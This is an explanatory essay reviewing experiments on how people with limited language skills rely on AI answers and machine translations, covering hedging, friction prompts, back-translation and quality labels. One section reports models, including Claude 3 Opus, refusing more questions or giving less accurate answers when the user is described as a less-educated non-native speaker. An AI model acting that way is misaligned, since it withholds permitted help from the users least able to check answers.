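The last column is a calculation. Participants saw no answers, so none of them accepted a wrong one. The calculation combines their choices about geography with the models' errors on a different set of questions, and the models date from 2024.

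The experiment also provides little evidence about weak readers. Rathi and colleagues sometimes refer to native speakers, but they required only that participants be bilingual and rate their own proficiency at C1 or above, the top two of the six levels on the European scale. These people could read both languages well, and many still chose to rely on an answer because of how it began.

Rathi and colleagues found that the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" so routinely that readers seem to discount them. This suggests another way that learners might understand every word and still misjudge the strength of a claim. A Japanese speaker who discounts "I think it's" in English might miss a real warning, and an English speaker reading Japanese might see doubt where there is none. The study didn't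 test learners, so this is only a guess.

### Worse answers for people with weaker English

The AI may also give some readers worse answers. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and MIT News' *Study* summarises the results. The researchers took questions from two standard tests, one on science and one on common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each one. The biographies differed in the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

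All three models were less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker of English or someone with less formal education. Accuracy fell most when it described someone who was both. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It answered some questions correctly for other users but refused to answer them for less educated users from Iran or Russia.

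These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times. The results show that a model can respond to a description of the user in this way, but not how large the effect is in current models or whether it still exists. The biographies are also more explicit than what most people type, but many chatbots now remember details from earlier conversations, so a model may have something like a biography without the user supplying one each time.

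If less fluent users get worse answers and also check them less well, the two effects multiply. Suppose an AI gives fluent users 10 wrong answers in every 100 and they notice half of them, so five get through. If it gives less fluent users 15 wrong answers in every 100 and they notice only a quarter, about 11 get through. The number of errors and the share missed are each one and a half times as large, so more than twice as many errors get through.

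These figures are invented, and none of the studies measured both effects in the same people. The true result could be smaller, for instance if less fluent users ask easier questions or double-check important answers with a friend, or larger if people who notice few errors come to trust the tool more. Refusals differ from errors because the user can see that there is no answer.

### Making people give reasons

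One possible remedy is to slow people down. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing function", or more loosely "friction", for a step that makes users think before they can continue. Tao and colleagues tested a simple version in their Cornell experiment, during a data science course. Students had up to 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions. Four were deliberately bad: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

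The main comparison involved 129 students. Half accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

The students who had to give reasons accepted at least as many of the sound suggestions as those who didn't, so they hadn't simply become more negative. In a further group that could accept every suggestion with a single choice, 32% did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% accepted them all, so the extra clicks alone apparently achieved little. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

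Half of the suggestions were bad, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. Tao and colleagues also can't tell whether the reasons helped students or whether the extra time spent on each decision did. Asking for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although general suspicion should have made them accept fewer sound suggestions too.

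Students often gave weak reasons for their decisions. Those who accepted the invented theory made comments like "extra evidence always nice". Among those who rejected it, 24 said it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant, and 18 of these gave no other reason. Only 14 students mentioned that it might be false. Some had tried to look it up, and others knew enough about theories of learning to be suspicious. Many students were therefore right to reject the theory, but their reason would not have led them to reject a false theory that supported their argument.

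Tao and colleagues conclude that giving reasons lets students apply knowledge they already have but doesn't teach them anything they lack. They worry that friction could mostly help people who are already well prepared. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they had no measure of the students' knowledge. They also didn't select students for their command of English or measure it, but the same worry seems to apply to language. A writer who can't tell "reduced" from "was associated with less" will probably justify the change by saying it sounds more natural, and having to write the reason in English would add to the work.

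In *From tool to scaffold* (2026), Alshehri, Lamouchi and colleagues had Saudi learners of English log their prompts, the AI's output and their reasons for accepting or rejecting it. The students' writing became more fluent and they rated their own critical thinking more highly. But the logs were one part of a larger course on working with AI, so, as Tao and colleagues point out, we can't tell what the logs contributed. The study also didn't measure how students responded to individual suggestions. Chen and Lou's translation students also had to explain every decision, and none of them accepted everything, but the study had no comparison group without that requirement.

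The wording of the question may matter as much as having to answer one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI first showed a plan and then a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some answered what-if questions about changing a step, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so an employer who went by staff opinion would probably choose the less effective kind.

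A better prompt might ask second-language writers to explain, in their first language, what the new sentence means and how it differs from what they intended. This would direct their attention to specific changes of meaning, and Zhao and colleagues found that such attention was associated with better revisions. The prompt would still fail when the writer misreads the new sentence, and none of these experiments tested it.

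## People who receive translations they cannot check: two experiments

Students revising an English essay with ChatGPT can at least read its suggestions, but people who barely know the language of a text can read only the software's translation. Deng and colleagues point out that most research on trust in machine learning has studied people who could rely on knowledge of the subject or on general knowledge. Two experiments by researchers at the University of Maryland included people who often could rely on neither. In one, museum visitors used English translations of Spanish messages to find a lost item. In the other, online workers decided which sentences of a translation from French were worth paying to have redone.

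### The lost item

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, ran their experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, DC. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps around the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a short Spanish message about a place she had been, with an English translation. They rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two photographs matched the Spanish message, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. They then learned whether they had chosen the right photograph.

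The first and last translations were correct, and the two in the middle were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error. Fluency errors made the English visibly odd but didn't point to the wrong photograph. One example was "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the last word should have been "tree". Adequacy errors changed the meaning and were either misleading, because the English matched the wrong photograph, or harmless.

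One message, for example, was "Había varias pantallas chicas" ("There were several small screens"). *Chicas* can also mean "girls", and the translation was "There were several girls in glasses". In the misleading version, one photograph showed several framed screens on a wall, and the other showed an audience watching a film of a smiling girl in glasses. Anyone who relied on the English would probably choose the second photograph, which was wrong. The harmless version used the same mistranslation with different photographs. The right one showed a globe covered in screens displaying women in glasses. Because it fitted both the Spanish and the English, a visitor could miss the error and still choose correctly.

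The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, partly by misspelling or cutting the Spanish text before translating it. The results therefore show how people respond to translation errors, not how often real tools make them.

### Who noticed the errors

Xiao and colleagues analysed the answers of 452 visitors and grouped the visitors by how much Spanish they said they knew. In this table, "yes" means a statistically significant difference from correct translations.

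| Spanish | Visitors | Rated fluency errors as worse | Rated adequacy errors as worse | Chose the wrong photograph more often after a misleading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last two columns are about what one would expect. You can't tell from "There were several girls in glasses" that the message was about screens. Knowing some Spanish did not protect people either, although this group included 78% of the visitors, and their knowledge presumably ranged from a few phrases to several years of study.

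Misleading errors made people much less likely to choose correctly. The main estimate was a coefficient of −2.18, which multiplies the odds of a correct choice by about 0.11. Someone with a 90% chance of choosing correctly from a good translation would drop to about 50%. This is only a rough guide, because the effect varied with how well people knew Spanish.

Surprisingly, visitors who knew no Spanish didn't mark down translations with fluency errors. They didn't need Spanish to see that "aol" isn't an English word or that "the children's bros in the library room" makes no sense. Native English speakers had picked out these errors when the researchers were preparing the materials. Perhaps these visitors felt unqualified to judge a translation from Spanish, and so didn't use the evidence they had.

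They may also have noticed the odd wording and found an excuse for it. Qiu and Pym (2024) observed this in *Fatal flaws?*, when they showed 16 people in Melbourne a clip from a Chinese historical drama with unedited machine-translated subtitles. In one scene, a girl at a market stall gives a price in *wen*, an old unit of currency, which the software translated as "words". Three viewers who knew no Chinese first suspected a mistranslation, but then decided that the girl wanted to be paid with a short conversation. Almost any oddity can look deliberate to people who don't know the culture, and an official reading a translated letter might likewise attribute a strange sentence to the writer's education or customs.

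The museum experiment doesn't show that people with no Spanish were unable to see fluency errors, because too few of them were tested. If the random assignment split the groups evenly, about 21 people with no Spanish saw fluency errors, compared with about 118 people with some Spanish. Each visitor saw only two wrong translations, both of the same kind, so the smaller group gave only about 42 ratings of fluency errors. A difference that is easy to detect in the larger group could go undetected in the smaller one. The encouraging result for highly proficient visitors is uncertain for the same reason. Only about 12 of them saw misleading errors, so they may have made slightly worse choices than usual without the experiment detecting it.

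Some of the test sentences also fit their categories badly. "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book" counted as a fluency error, but it is grammatical and could describe an exhibit in a language museum. "I listened to the babbles of a little baby" counted as an adequacy error, but it omits only that the baby was a girl, so visitors could rate it as correct without being careless.

### Did people believe the translations?

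Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who knew little Spanish relied on bad translations because they didn't know what else to do, not because they were sure the translations were right. Of the three reasons for unchecked output, this would be a lack of means rather than too much trust.

Their main evidence is that less proficient visitors were less confident. The coefficient was 0.225. If it applies to each step between the three groups, one step up in Spanish proficiency multiplied the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.25. That is a small effect, and because it is relative, people with no Spanish could still have been fairly confident. The question was also about confidence in their choice of photograph, and someone might trust a translation completely but still hesitate between two similar pictures.

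The quality ratings support the researchers' explanation better. Visitors with more Spanish rated the translations more highly, especially, it seems, the correct ones. Those with less Spanish were apparently more reluctant to call even a good translation correct, which suggests they didn't trust the translations blindly. But people were about as confident in their choice of photograph after a misleading translation as after a correct one, so any general doubts they had didn't increase when the translation was wrong.

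At the end, the researchers asked visitors whether they had judged the translations with no particular strategy, by comparing the Spanish with the English, or by using their knowledge of Spanish. Relative to choosing "no strategy", less proficient visitors were more likely than proficient ones to say that they had compared the texts. Many of them therefore had a strategy, but it didn't work. Comparing can occasionally help someone who knows no Spanish. One message ended in *auditorio*, which the software translated as "classroom". An English speaker might well guess that it meant "auditorium", but would have no such clue for *pantallas chicas*.

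The question could not show whether visitors trusted the translation, because none of the options was "I assumed the translation was right". Visitors who trusted the software and visitors who felt lost would both have had to choose "no strategy". The estimates also look unstable. One step up in Spanish ability was estimated to multiply the odds of choosing "I used my Spanish" over "no strategy" by more than 20,000, probably because people with no Spanish could hardly choose the first option.

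Participants had to choose a photograph and couldn't ask a Spanish speaker or decline to answer. Even in the misleading condition, following the English translation gave the right answer in two of the four rounds, so people who doubted it would have done no better on average by tossing a coin. We don't know how many would have called an interpreter if they could.

The stakes were also low. People with more to lose might have read the English carefully enough to notice "aol", though reading more carefully would not have helped them work out that the girls in glasses were screens. Xiao and colleagues suggest that museum visitors who volunteer for research may already examine translations more closely than most people. The experiment is good evidence that people followed translations they had no reliable way to check, but it doesn't establish how far they believed them.

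### Paying for a better translation

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could learn where a translation system tends to fail. Participants could either accept the translation or pay for an alternative.

The researchers recruited 45 people through Prolific, nearly all of them proficient in English. Each participant was given 16 short passages of spoken French, which the speech system Whisper had translated into English. For each sentence, the participant could play the French, read the English, and either accept the translation or request a professional one. A separate language model then used the resulting text to answer a multiple-choice question about the passage, so that participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. The model had answered all 16 questions correctly from a good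 English version, so a wrong answer meant that the text still contained a serious translation error.

A right answer was worth 12 points, minus a share for each sentence the participant had asked to have redone. A wrong answer cost six points. Suppose a passage about a football match has four sentences, the question is about the final score, and the software has mistranslated the score in the third sentence:

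| Sentences redone | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong | −6 |
| The third only | Right | 9 |
| The third and one other | Right | 6 |
| The first and second | Wrong | −6 |
| All four | Right | 0 |

Accepting everything would have earned the full 12 points if the passage had contained no serious error, so the best strategy was to request a new translation only where an error was likely to affect the answer. Minor mistakes weren't worth fixing, as is often true when an official needs only one fact from a long letter.

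Eleven of the 16 translations contained an error that led to a wrong answer. A participant who accepted every sentence would have finished with −6 points, and one who had every sentence redone would have finished with zero. Participants with basic French averaged 38.5 points, those with intermediate French 40.5 and fluent speakers 57.0. All three groups did better than either of these strategies, but not by much. If every passage had four sentences and no more than one serious error, a perfect player would have scored 159, and someone who had two random sentences redone in each passage would have averaged 30, not far below the basic group.

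### Why some people learned and others did not

Overall, participants scored more points as the game went on, and the software answered more questions correctly. The intermediate group improved fastest. Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers did well from the start and had less to learn, while intermediate speakers began badly but soon recognised where the system tended to fail.

The basic group's scores fell. They asked for more and more sentences to be redone, apparently to avoid the six-point penalty, without getting much better at choosing the right ones. They had learned to trust the system less, which is useful, but not when to trust it. They could tell from a bad result that something in the passage was wrong. To learn from that, they also needed to connect it with something they could recognise next time, such as a name the system had misheard, which is easier for someone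 who knows what the speaker said. Someone with intermediate French can replay a suspicious sentence and catch enough of it to find the mistake. Someone with basic French can't tell how the system failed, so asking for more re-translations is a reasonable response.

The way the researchers formed the groups probably exaggerates this contrast. Participants first rated their own French. Because such ratings are unreliable, the researchers adjusted them using four exercises during the game, in which participants judged the quality of translations. People whose judgements were close to the scores from an automatic measure could move up a group, and people whose judgements were far off could move down. A participant with basic French who was good at spotting errors might therefore have counted as intermediate, so the basic group was partly selected for being poor at judging translations.

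The groups were also small, with 13 basic, 18 intermediate and 14 fluent participants. Han and colleagues report significance tests for final scores but not for rates of improvement, and the final scores of the basic and intermediate groups barely differed. A little knowledge of a language could plausibly help people learn from a system's mistakes, but this experiment alone doesn't prove it.

The skills people learned may not help much with better software. They improved most at spotting errors that made the English incomplete or unnatural and those caused by unclear sound. When asked what they had learned to look for, they most often said unnaturally literal translation. They were worst at using the subject of the passage as a clue, even though Whisper did worse on sport than on science. Stronger systems produce fewer awkward sentences, so people who have learned to look for awkwardness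 may assume that a translation without it is correct.

### Transcripts and highlighted errors

Han and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. A third of the participants saw the system's transcript of the spoken French. Another third saw the English translation with highlights on the words that a quality-checking program had marked as likely errors. The rest had no help.

| Average final score | Basic French | Intermediate French | Fluent French | Everyone | Questions answered correctly |
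|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 70.0% |

Transcripts helped the intermediate group most and did not help the basic group. A transcript can show that the system misheard a word, which explains an error that would otherwise look random, but only someone who can read French would notice. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts than without, perhaps because they read the transcript instead of listening carefully. Each average comes from only four to seven people, so one or two unusual players could account for several of these differences.

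People who saw highlights answered the most questions correctly but earned the fewest points. They often asked for a new translation of anything highlighted, even when the error didn't matter. Han and colleagues call this over-reliance on the highlights and conclude that highlighting is less suitable for teaching people how a system behaves.

Highlighting looks better as a way of preventing mistakes, though, than it does in the scores, which depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. People with highlights got almost one more question right out of 16 than people with no help. If the penalty had been about 16 points instead of six, and everyone had behaved the same way, the two groups would have tied. In a hospital or an asylum office, a missed error could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary request to a translator. Highlights also require no French, and the basic group got 69% of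 questions right with them, against 64% without help.

A real office couldn't expect highlights this good, however, because the program that produced them could compare the translation with the correct English text. A practical tool would have to find the errors without a correct translation, since anyone who had one wouldn't need the software's version.

### Having the original on the screen

A simpler form of help is to show the original next to the translation. The museum visitors had the Spanish in front of them in every round, but this wasn't enough to protect the less proficient ones. Their limited Spanish may not fully explain this. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* that people's ratings can fail to reflect what a translation has lost even when they can read both texts.

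The researchers asked 306 people, almost all native English speakers, to try a translation system called TransLingo. It supposedly translated an English text into Chinese and back into English, and participants saw the original and the final version together. The researchers had actually prepared everything in advance. Some participants got simple stories, with sentences of about 15 words. Others got passages from an old English translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences of about 72 words.

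The final English came in two versions. ChatGPT produced one by rewriting the original to make it easy to read. A researcher produced the other by revising ChatGPT's text to restore material that ChatGPT had simplified or left out. Participants rated the overall quality of the translation compared with the original, on a scale from 1 to 7. In this table, overlap is the number of content words that the two texts share, as a percentage of all the distinct content words in either.

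| Original | Version | Overlap with original | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | Easy to read | 38% | 5.27 |
| Simple story | More faithful | 71% | 5.85 |
| Marcus Aurelius | Easy to read | 14% | 5.21 |
| Marcus Aurelius | More faithful | 45% | 5.23 |

People preferred the more faithful version of the simple stories. They rated the two versions of Marcus Aurelius the same, although one kept far more of his words. A good paraphrase can change many words without losing the meaning, but the more faithful version was also closer to the original on two other automatic measures. Ratings of trust in TransLingo also differed between versions for the stories, but not reliably for Marcus Aurelius.

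Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap", meaning that people can see the source but cannot tell what the translation has kept. That may have been what happened, but participants gave only one overall rating and were not asked to look for omissions. Some may have noticed the missing material and decided that a readable Marcus Aurelius was worth the loss. The researchers also used only two texts of each kind, and they collected ratings of the easy and faithful versions in separate periods between 2023 and 2025 rather than randomly assigning people to them.

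Even so, these people had an advantage that someone reading a translated letter lacks. Attaching the original to a file is still worthwhile, because a colleague who reads the language can check the translation later. But attaching it shouldn't count as a check by someone who can't read the original, and even someone who can may be unable to check a long legal document.

### Learning from errors outside an experiment

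Participants in both Maryland experiments quickly found out when a translation was bad. Martindale and Carpuat (2018) had argued in *Fluency Over Adequacy* that such feedback matters a great deal, because awkward wording can lower trust immediately, but an error of meaning can do so only if the user later learns that the translation was wrong.

The museum visitors' final ratings fit this argument. The researchers asked how willing they would be to use the translation tool again, on a scale from 1 to 5. Visitors who had seen harmless adequacy errors averaged 3.00. Those who had seen misleading errors, and so had often learned that they had chosen the wrong photograph, averaged 2.90, and those who had seen fluency errors averaged 2.81. Both averages were significantly below 3.00. People's level of Spanish made no detectable difference.

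Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that experiencing the effects of an error can make people reconsider a tool, and they suggest using similar games to teach the public about machine translation. But the differences are tiny, and the researchers didn't ask the question before the game, so we can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. People who had seen gibberish that did them no harm were also at least as put off as those the tool had misled.

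Outside the experiments, mistakes are less frequent and rarely come with such prompt feedback. Half of the museum translations were wrong, as were 11 of the 16 in the French game. Martindale and Carpuat cite 434 misleading translations among 43,911 segments (about 1%) from systems entered in a 2016 contest. At that rate, someone who reads ten translated sentences a week would meet a misleading one about every ten weeks, usually without finding out. With today's better systems, it could happen less often.

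Even people who notice errors don't necessarily lose trust. Ten of Qiu and Pym's 16 viewers pointed out at least one mistake in the subtitles, but only the three who had found the most said that the mistakes had reduced their trust. Six said they hadn't, because there were few enough to tolerate or because they were used to bad subtitles. One said that mistakes wouldn't matter if she was already invested in a programme. That tolerance is sensible for a television drama, where a misunderstanding does no harm, but people may carry it over to a tool they also use at work.

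Knowing some of the language didn't always help. One learner of Chinese heard the characters say "Jinling", the name of the capital, but the subtitles called it "Golden" and "Golden Tomb". Unlike most of the museum visitors, she was able to check the translation against the original, but when asked for the name afterwards, she decided to trust the subtitles over what she had heard.

People can also overrate a tool by testing it on the wrong things. In January 2025, the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu added automatic translation after an influx of American users. Sui He (2026), in *Machine Translation in the Wild*, analysed 6,723 comments on the company's announcements. Of those that expressed an opinion, 78% were positive. Many users had tried the feature on internet slang, abbreviations, Morse code and strings of numbers, one of which it decoded as "I LOVE YOU". They were delighted when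 it worked, but few tried it on long sentences in ordinary language.

Testing the tool on their own puzzles was natural because users already knew the answers and could tell at once whether it had solved them. But decoding a puzzle is a different skill from translating a landlord's letter. Sui He worries that users will assume the tool is equally good at both, although the comments don't show whether they did. A better test would use ordinary letters for which the user already has a reliable translation, though few people who can't read a language have such letters.

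## People who send translations they cannot read: two experiments

The museum visitors whom Xiao and colleagues tested had to work out what somebody else meant. People who send a translation they cannot read, like the official with the water notice, know what they meant but have to work out whether the translation says it. Their advantage is that they can have the translation turned back into English and compare the result with the original.

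Two experiments tested how well people use this kind of help. In one, Americans who knew little or no Spanish decided whether to share translated Covid-19 guidance with a neighbour. In the other, doctors who knew no Chinese decided whether to give patients translated hospital instructions.

### Five checking aids

Suppose the official has the faulty translation, "Beba el agua del grifo antes del viernes", on the screen and wants to check it before sending it. These are invented examples of what five aids might show:

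| Aid | What the official might see |
|---|---|
| Back-translation | "Drink the tap water before Friday" |
| Quality estimation | "Retains most of the meaning" |
| Error highlights | The Spanish sentence, with "Beba" in red |
| Explanation by a language model | "The translation leaves out 'not', which reverses the instruction" |
| Answer table | "What should people do with tap water before Friday?" From the original: "Not drink it". From the translation: "Drink it" |

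Back-translation uses translation software to turn the translation back into the original language. Quality estimation uses a program trained on people's ratings of earlier translations to predict how a person would rate this one. Error highlighting is similar but marks the words that seem wrong. It has no correct translation to compare with, unlike the highlighting in the French game.

A language model can also read both texts and describe any problems in a few sentences. To make the answer table, a language model writes questions about the original and answers them twice, first from the original and then from a back-translation. The sender sees the two sets of answers side by side.

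All of these can fail. A quality score covers the whole sentence, so a missing "no" may barely lower it. Highlights mark words the sender can't read. An explanation can sound convincing but be wrong. An answer table covers only the points in the questions, and because the questions come from the original, they may miss something the software added. The table also depends on back-translation, which has its own problems.

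### How back-translation reveals, hides and invents errors

In the water notice example, back-translation reveals the error. The official typed "Do not drink the tap water before Friday" and sees "Drink the tap water before Friday", so they can notice the difference without knowing Spanish.

Suppose a nurse wants to tell a patient, "Call us if your stool is black", because black stools can be a sign of internal bleeding. The software produces "Llámenos si su taburete es negro", but a *taburete* is a stool for sitting on. The back-translation matches the original word for word because the English word "stool" has both meanings. It therefore hides the error and gives the nurse more reason to trust a useless instruction.

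Back-translation can also make a translation look worse than it is. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, give an example from real hospital instructions. The original English was "you had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". Google Translate put this into Chinese and then back into English as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The Chinese marks the event as completed, so the change from past to present tense happened in the translation back into English, but the "injection" is in the Chinese too. A doctor who knows no Chinese can't tell which of these changes the patient will see.

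Specialists have warned for decades against checking a translation by translating it back. Somers (2005) quotes a website that advised people to test a translation by sending a phrase "on a round trip through the translation engine", and notes that the dangers were already well known. Aiken (2010) explains that a bad result may come from an error in either direction, and that a good result may hide a poor outward translation. Many differences between the original and the back-translation are also harmless. In one of Aiken's examples, "Where is the store?" is translated into Dutch and back as "Where is the shop?"

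Chatbots also create a risk when someone asks for a translation and then, in the same conversation, asks for it to be translated back. The original is still in the conversation, so the chatbot may simply repeat it. Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, avoided this by making a separate request for each direction. They had four language models translate 22 patient-education documents into eight languages and back, then scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, from 0 to 1.

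They also had professional translations of the same documents translated back into the original language. These scored between 0.92 and 0.94, while the models' own translations averaged from 0.92 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models may have translated better than the professionals, but a close match doesn't prove quality, because a literal translation tends to come back closer to the original than one a professional has rephrased to sound natural.

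### Sharing Covid-19 guidance with a neighbour

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers in the US and analysed the answers of 72. Each participant saw 20 English sentences with Spanish translations. For each translation, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw an aid and answered both questions again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four kinds of aid for all 20 sentences.

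The errors were synthetic, made by deliberately changing correct Spanish translations. Five bilingual people judged which versions were safe to share. The experiment used ten good translations and ten bad ones. Five of the good ones had small flaws, such as a spelling mistake. Nine of the bad ones had a critical error, usually an altered or missing detail.

In the next table, "right to wrong" is the share of all decisions in which a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the aid. "Stayed wrong" is the share in which the participant was wrong both before and after seeing it. Ki and colleagues call the first over-reliance and the second under-reliance.

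| Aid | Correct before | Correct after | Right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every aid except the highlights produced a statistically significant improvement. Participants with the answer table had the best final accuracy, and Ki and colleagues describe it as the most effective aid. But that group was the most accurate before it saw the table. Its accuracy rose by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for back-translation, and the difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant. With only 18 people in each group, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the table to a plain back-translation.

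Also, no group looked at the sentences a second time without an aid, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. But that can't explain why some aids worked better than others.

The poor result for highlights is unsurprising because, as one participant objected, the tool marked words as wrong but "doesn't tell me what the meaning of the translation is". People given highlights also reported the most mental effort. Participants found explanations just as helpful as back-translations and answer tables, but they more often changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading an explanation.

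### Good and bad translations

Participants were better at recognising good translations than bad ones:

| Aid | Good translations judged correctly | Bad translations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 50.9% |
| Error highlights | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanation | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Answer table | 84.8% | 68.7% |

Without help, people were willing to share about half of the bad translations. Even with the answer table, they would have shared 31% of them. This is over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong output. Ki and colleagues use the term differently, and include cases where an explanation led someone not to share a good translation. Such cases made up 31 of the 48 times that people changed a right answer to a wrong one after reading an explanation. The explanations seem to have made people more suspicious of translations in general.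 People who read them caught many more bad translations than people without help but did slightly worse on good ones.

Back-translation sometimes gave false reassurance. Participants in the back-translation group made 180 decisions about bad translations. In 16 of them, they had meant to ask for a review but decided the translation was safe after seeing the English. In another 52, they were willing to share the translation both before and after seeing the English. In 37, they had been ready to share it but changed their minds.

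The synthetic errors probably made back-translation look more useful than it would be in an office. If someone changes one fact in a good Spanish sentence, it will usually come back as good English with that fact changed. Mistakes made by the software itself are often harder to catch this way. The software may pick the wrong sense of a word, as with the *taburete*, and translating back can then restore the right one.

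About half the translations these participants saw were bad, which also affects what the percentages mean in practice. Suppose an office sends 1,000 translations, of which 20 are bad, and its staff use an answer table as accurately as the participants did. They would still send out about six of the bad ones, and they would ask for a bilingual review of about 163 translations, only 14 of them bad. Without any aid, they would send out about ten bad translations and ask for about 270 reviews. The table would help, but the office would still need a lot of reviewers, and staff who rarely see an error might become less careful than the participants were.

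### Accuracy weighted by confidence

Both experiments also used a measure called confidence-weighted accuracy, which gives people more credit for being right when they are sure and a larger penalty for being wrong when they are sure:

confidence-weighted accuracy = (1/N) × the sum, over N decisions, of s × c/5

Here, s is +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence from 1 to 5. Suppose the official is right about one translation with a confidence of 5 and wrong about another with a confidence of 2. Her score is (5/5 − 2/5) ÷ 2 = 0.3. If she had been wrong about the first and right about the second, with the same confidence in each, her score would have been −0.3, although her accuracy would still have been 50%.

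In the Spanish experiment, the final scores were 0.24 for highlights, 0.35 for explanations, 0.39 for back-translation and 0.49 for the answer table. The four ranked in the same order on plain accuracy.

Both experiments use this score as a measure of appropriate reliance, but confidence alone can also raise it. Someone who is right 60% of the time scores 0.12 if they always give a confidence of 3, and 0.20 if they always give a 5. Their judgement is no better in the second case, and they are certain even about the 40% they get wrong. An aid that only makes people more confident can therefore raise the score, as long as they are right more than half the time.

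### Doctors and discharge instructions

Mehandru and colleagues tested 65 doctors who worked or trained in the US and knew no Chinese. The researchers took 28 sentences from six real sets of discharge instructions, which tell emergency patients what to do after they go home, and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Three doctors who knew both languages judged whether each translation conveyed the meaning and how much harm it could do. They found 15 translations adequate and 13 inadequate. Nine carried at least a moderate clinical risk, and one of those was life-threatening.

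The doctors first decided, without help, whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. They then went through the same sentences again, 35 of them with a back-translation and 30 with a quality label. The researchers told them to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient and to ignore legal requirements, such as US rules on human review.

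The three labels were based on scores from a quality-estimation program, which rates each translation from −1 to 1. The researchers labelled translations scoring above 0.101 as "consistent with the source", those scoring from 0.072 to 0.101 as keeping most of the meaning, and those scoring lower as having lost significant parts of it. They chose these thresholds using one bilingual doctor's judgements of 125 other sentences. The middle band is so narrow that a drop of 0.03 could move a translation from the top label to the bottom one.

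Doctors who saw the labels improved their confidence-weighted accuracy from 11.2 to 19.6, apparently on a scale where 100 is perfect. Doctors who saw back-translations barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. Some of the first group's gain could have come from greater confidence, for the reason just given. But back-translation did much better on most of the dangerous sentences:

| Instruction | Clinical risk of the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality labels |
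|---|---|---|---|
| Restart two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take two antibiotics for seven days | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Don't drink alcohol or drive while taking this painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

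### Why the two aids helped with different things

The labels helped overall because 10 of the 15 adequate translations received the top label, which gave doctors a reason to hand them over. Back-translations of good Chinese often contain odd English, such as "vein injection", so a careful doctor may hold back a translation that would have been fine. Doctors with labels scored better on the adequate translations, while those with back-translations scored better on the inadequate ones.

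The labels were much less reliable for dangerous translations. Of the nine that carried at least a moderate risk, two received the top label, five the middle one, and only two the lowest. The program predicts general quality, so it does not account for the fact that losing a few words about an antibiotic matters more than losing a few polite words.

The doctors' decisions followed the labels closely. The epilepsy instruction had the lowest label, and 80% of the doctors who saw it made the right decision. The two high-risk translations both had the middle label, and only 53% decided correctly on the one about antibiotics and 37% on the one about the knee. A doctor who reads that a translation keeps most of the meaning can't tell whether the missing part is important, such as a dose.

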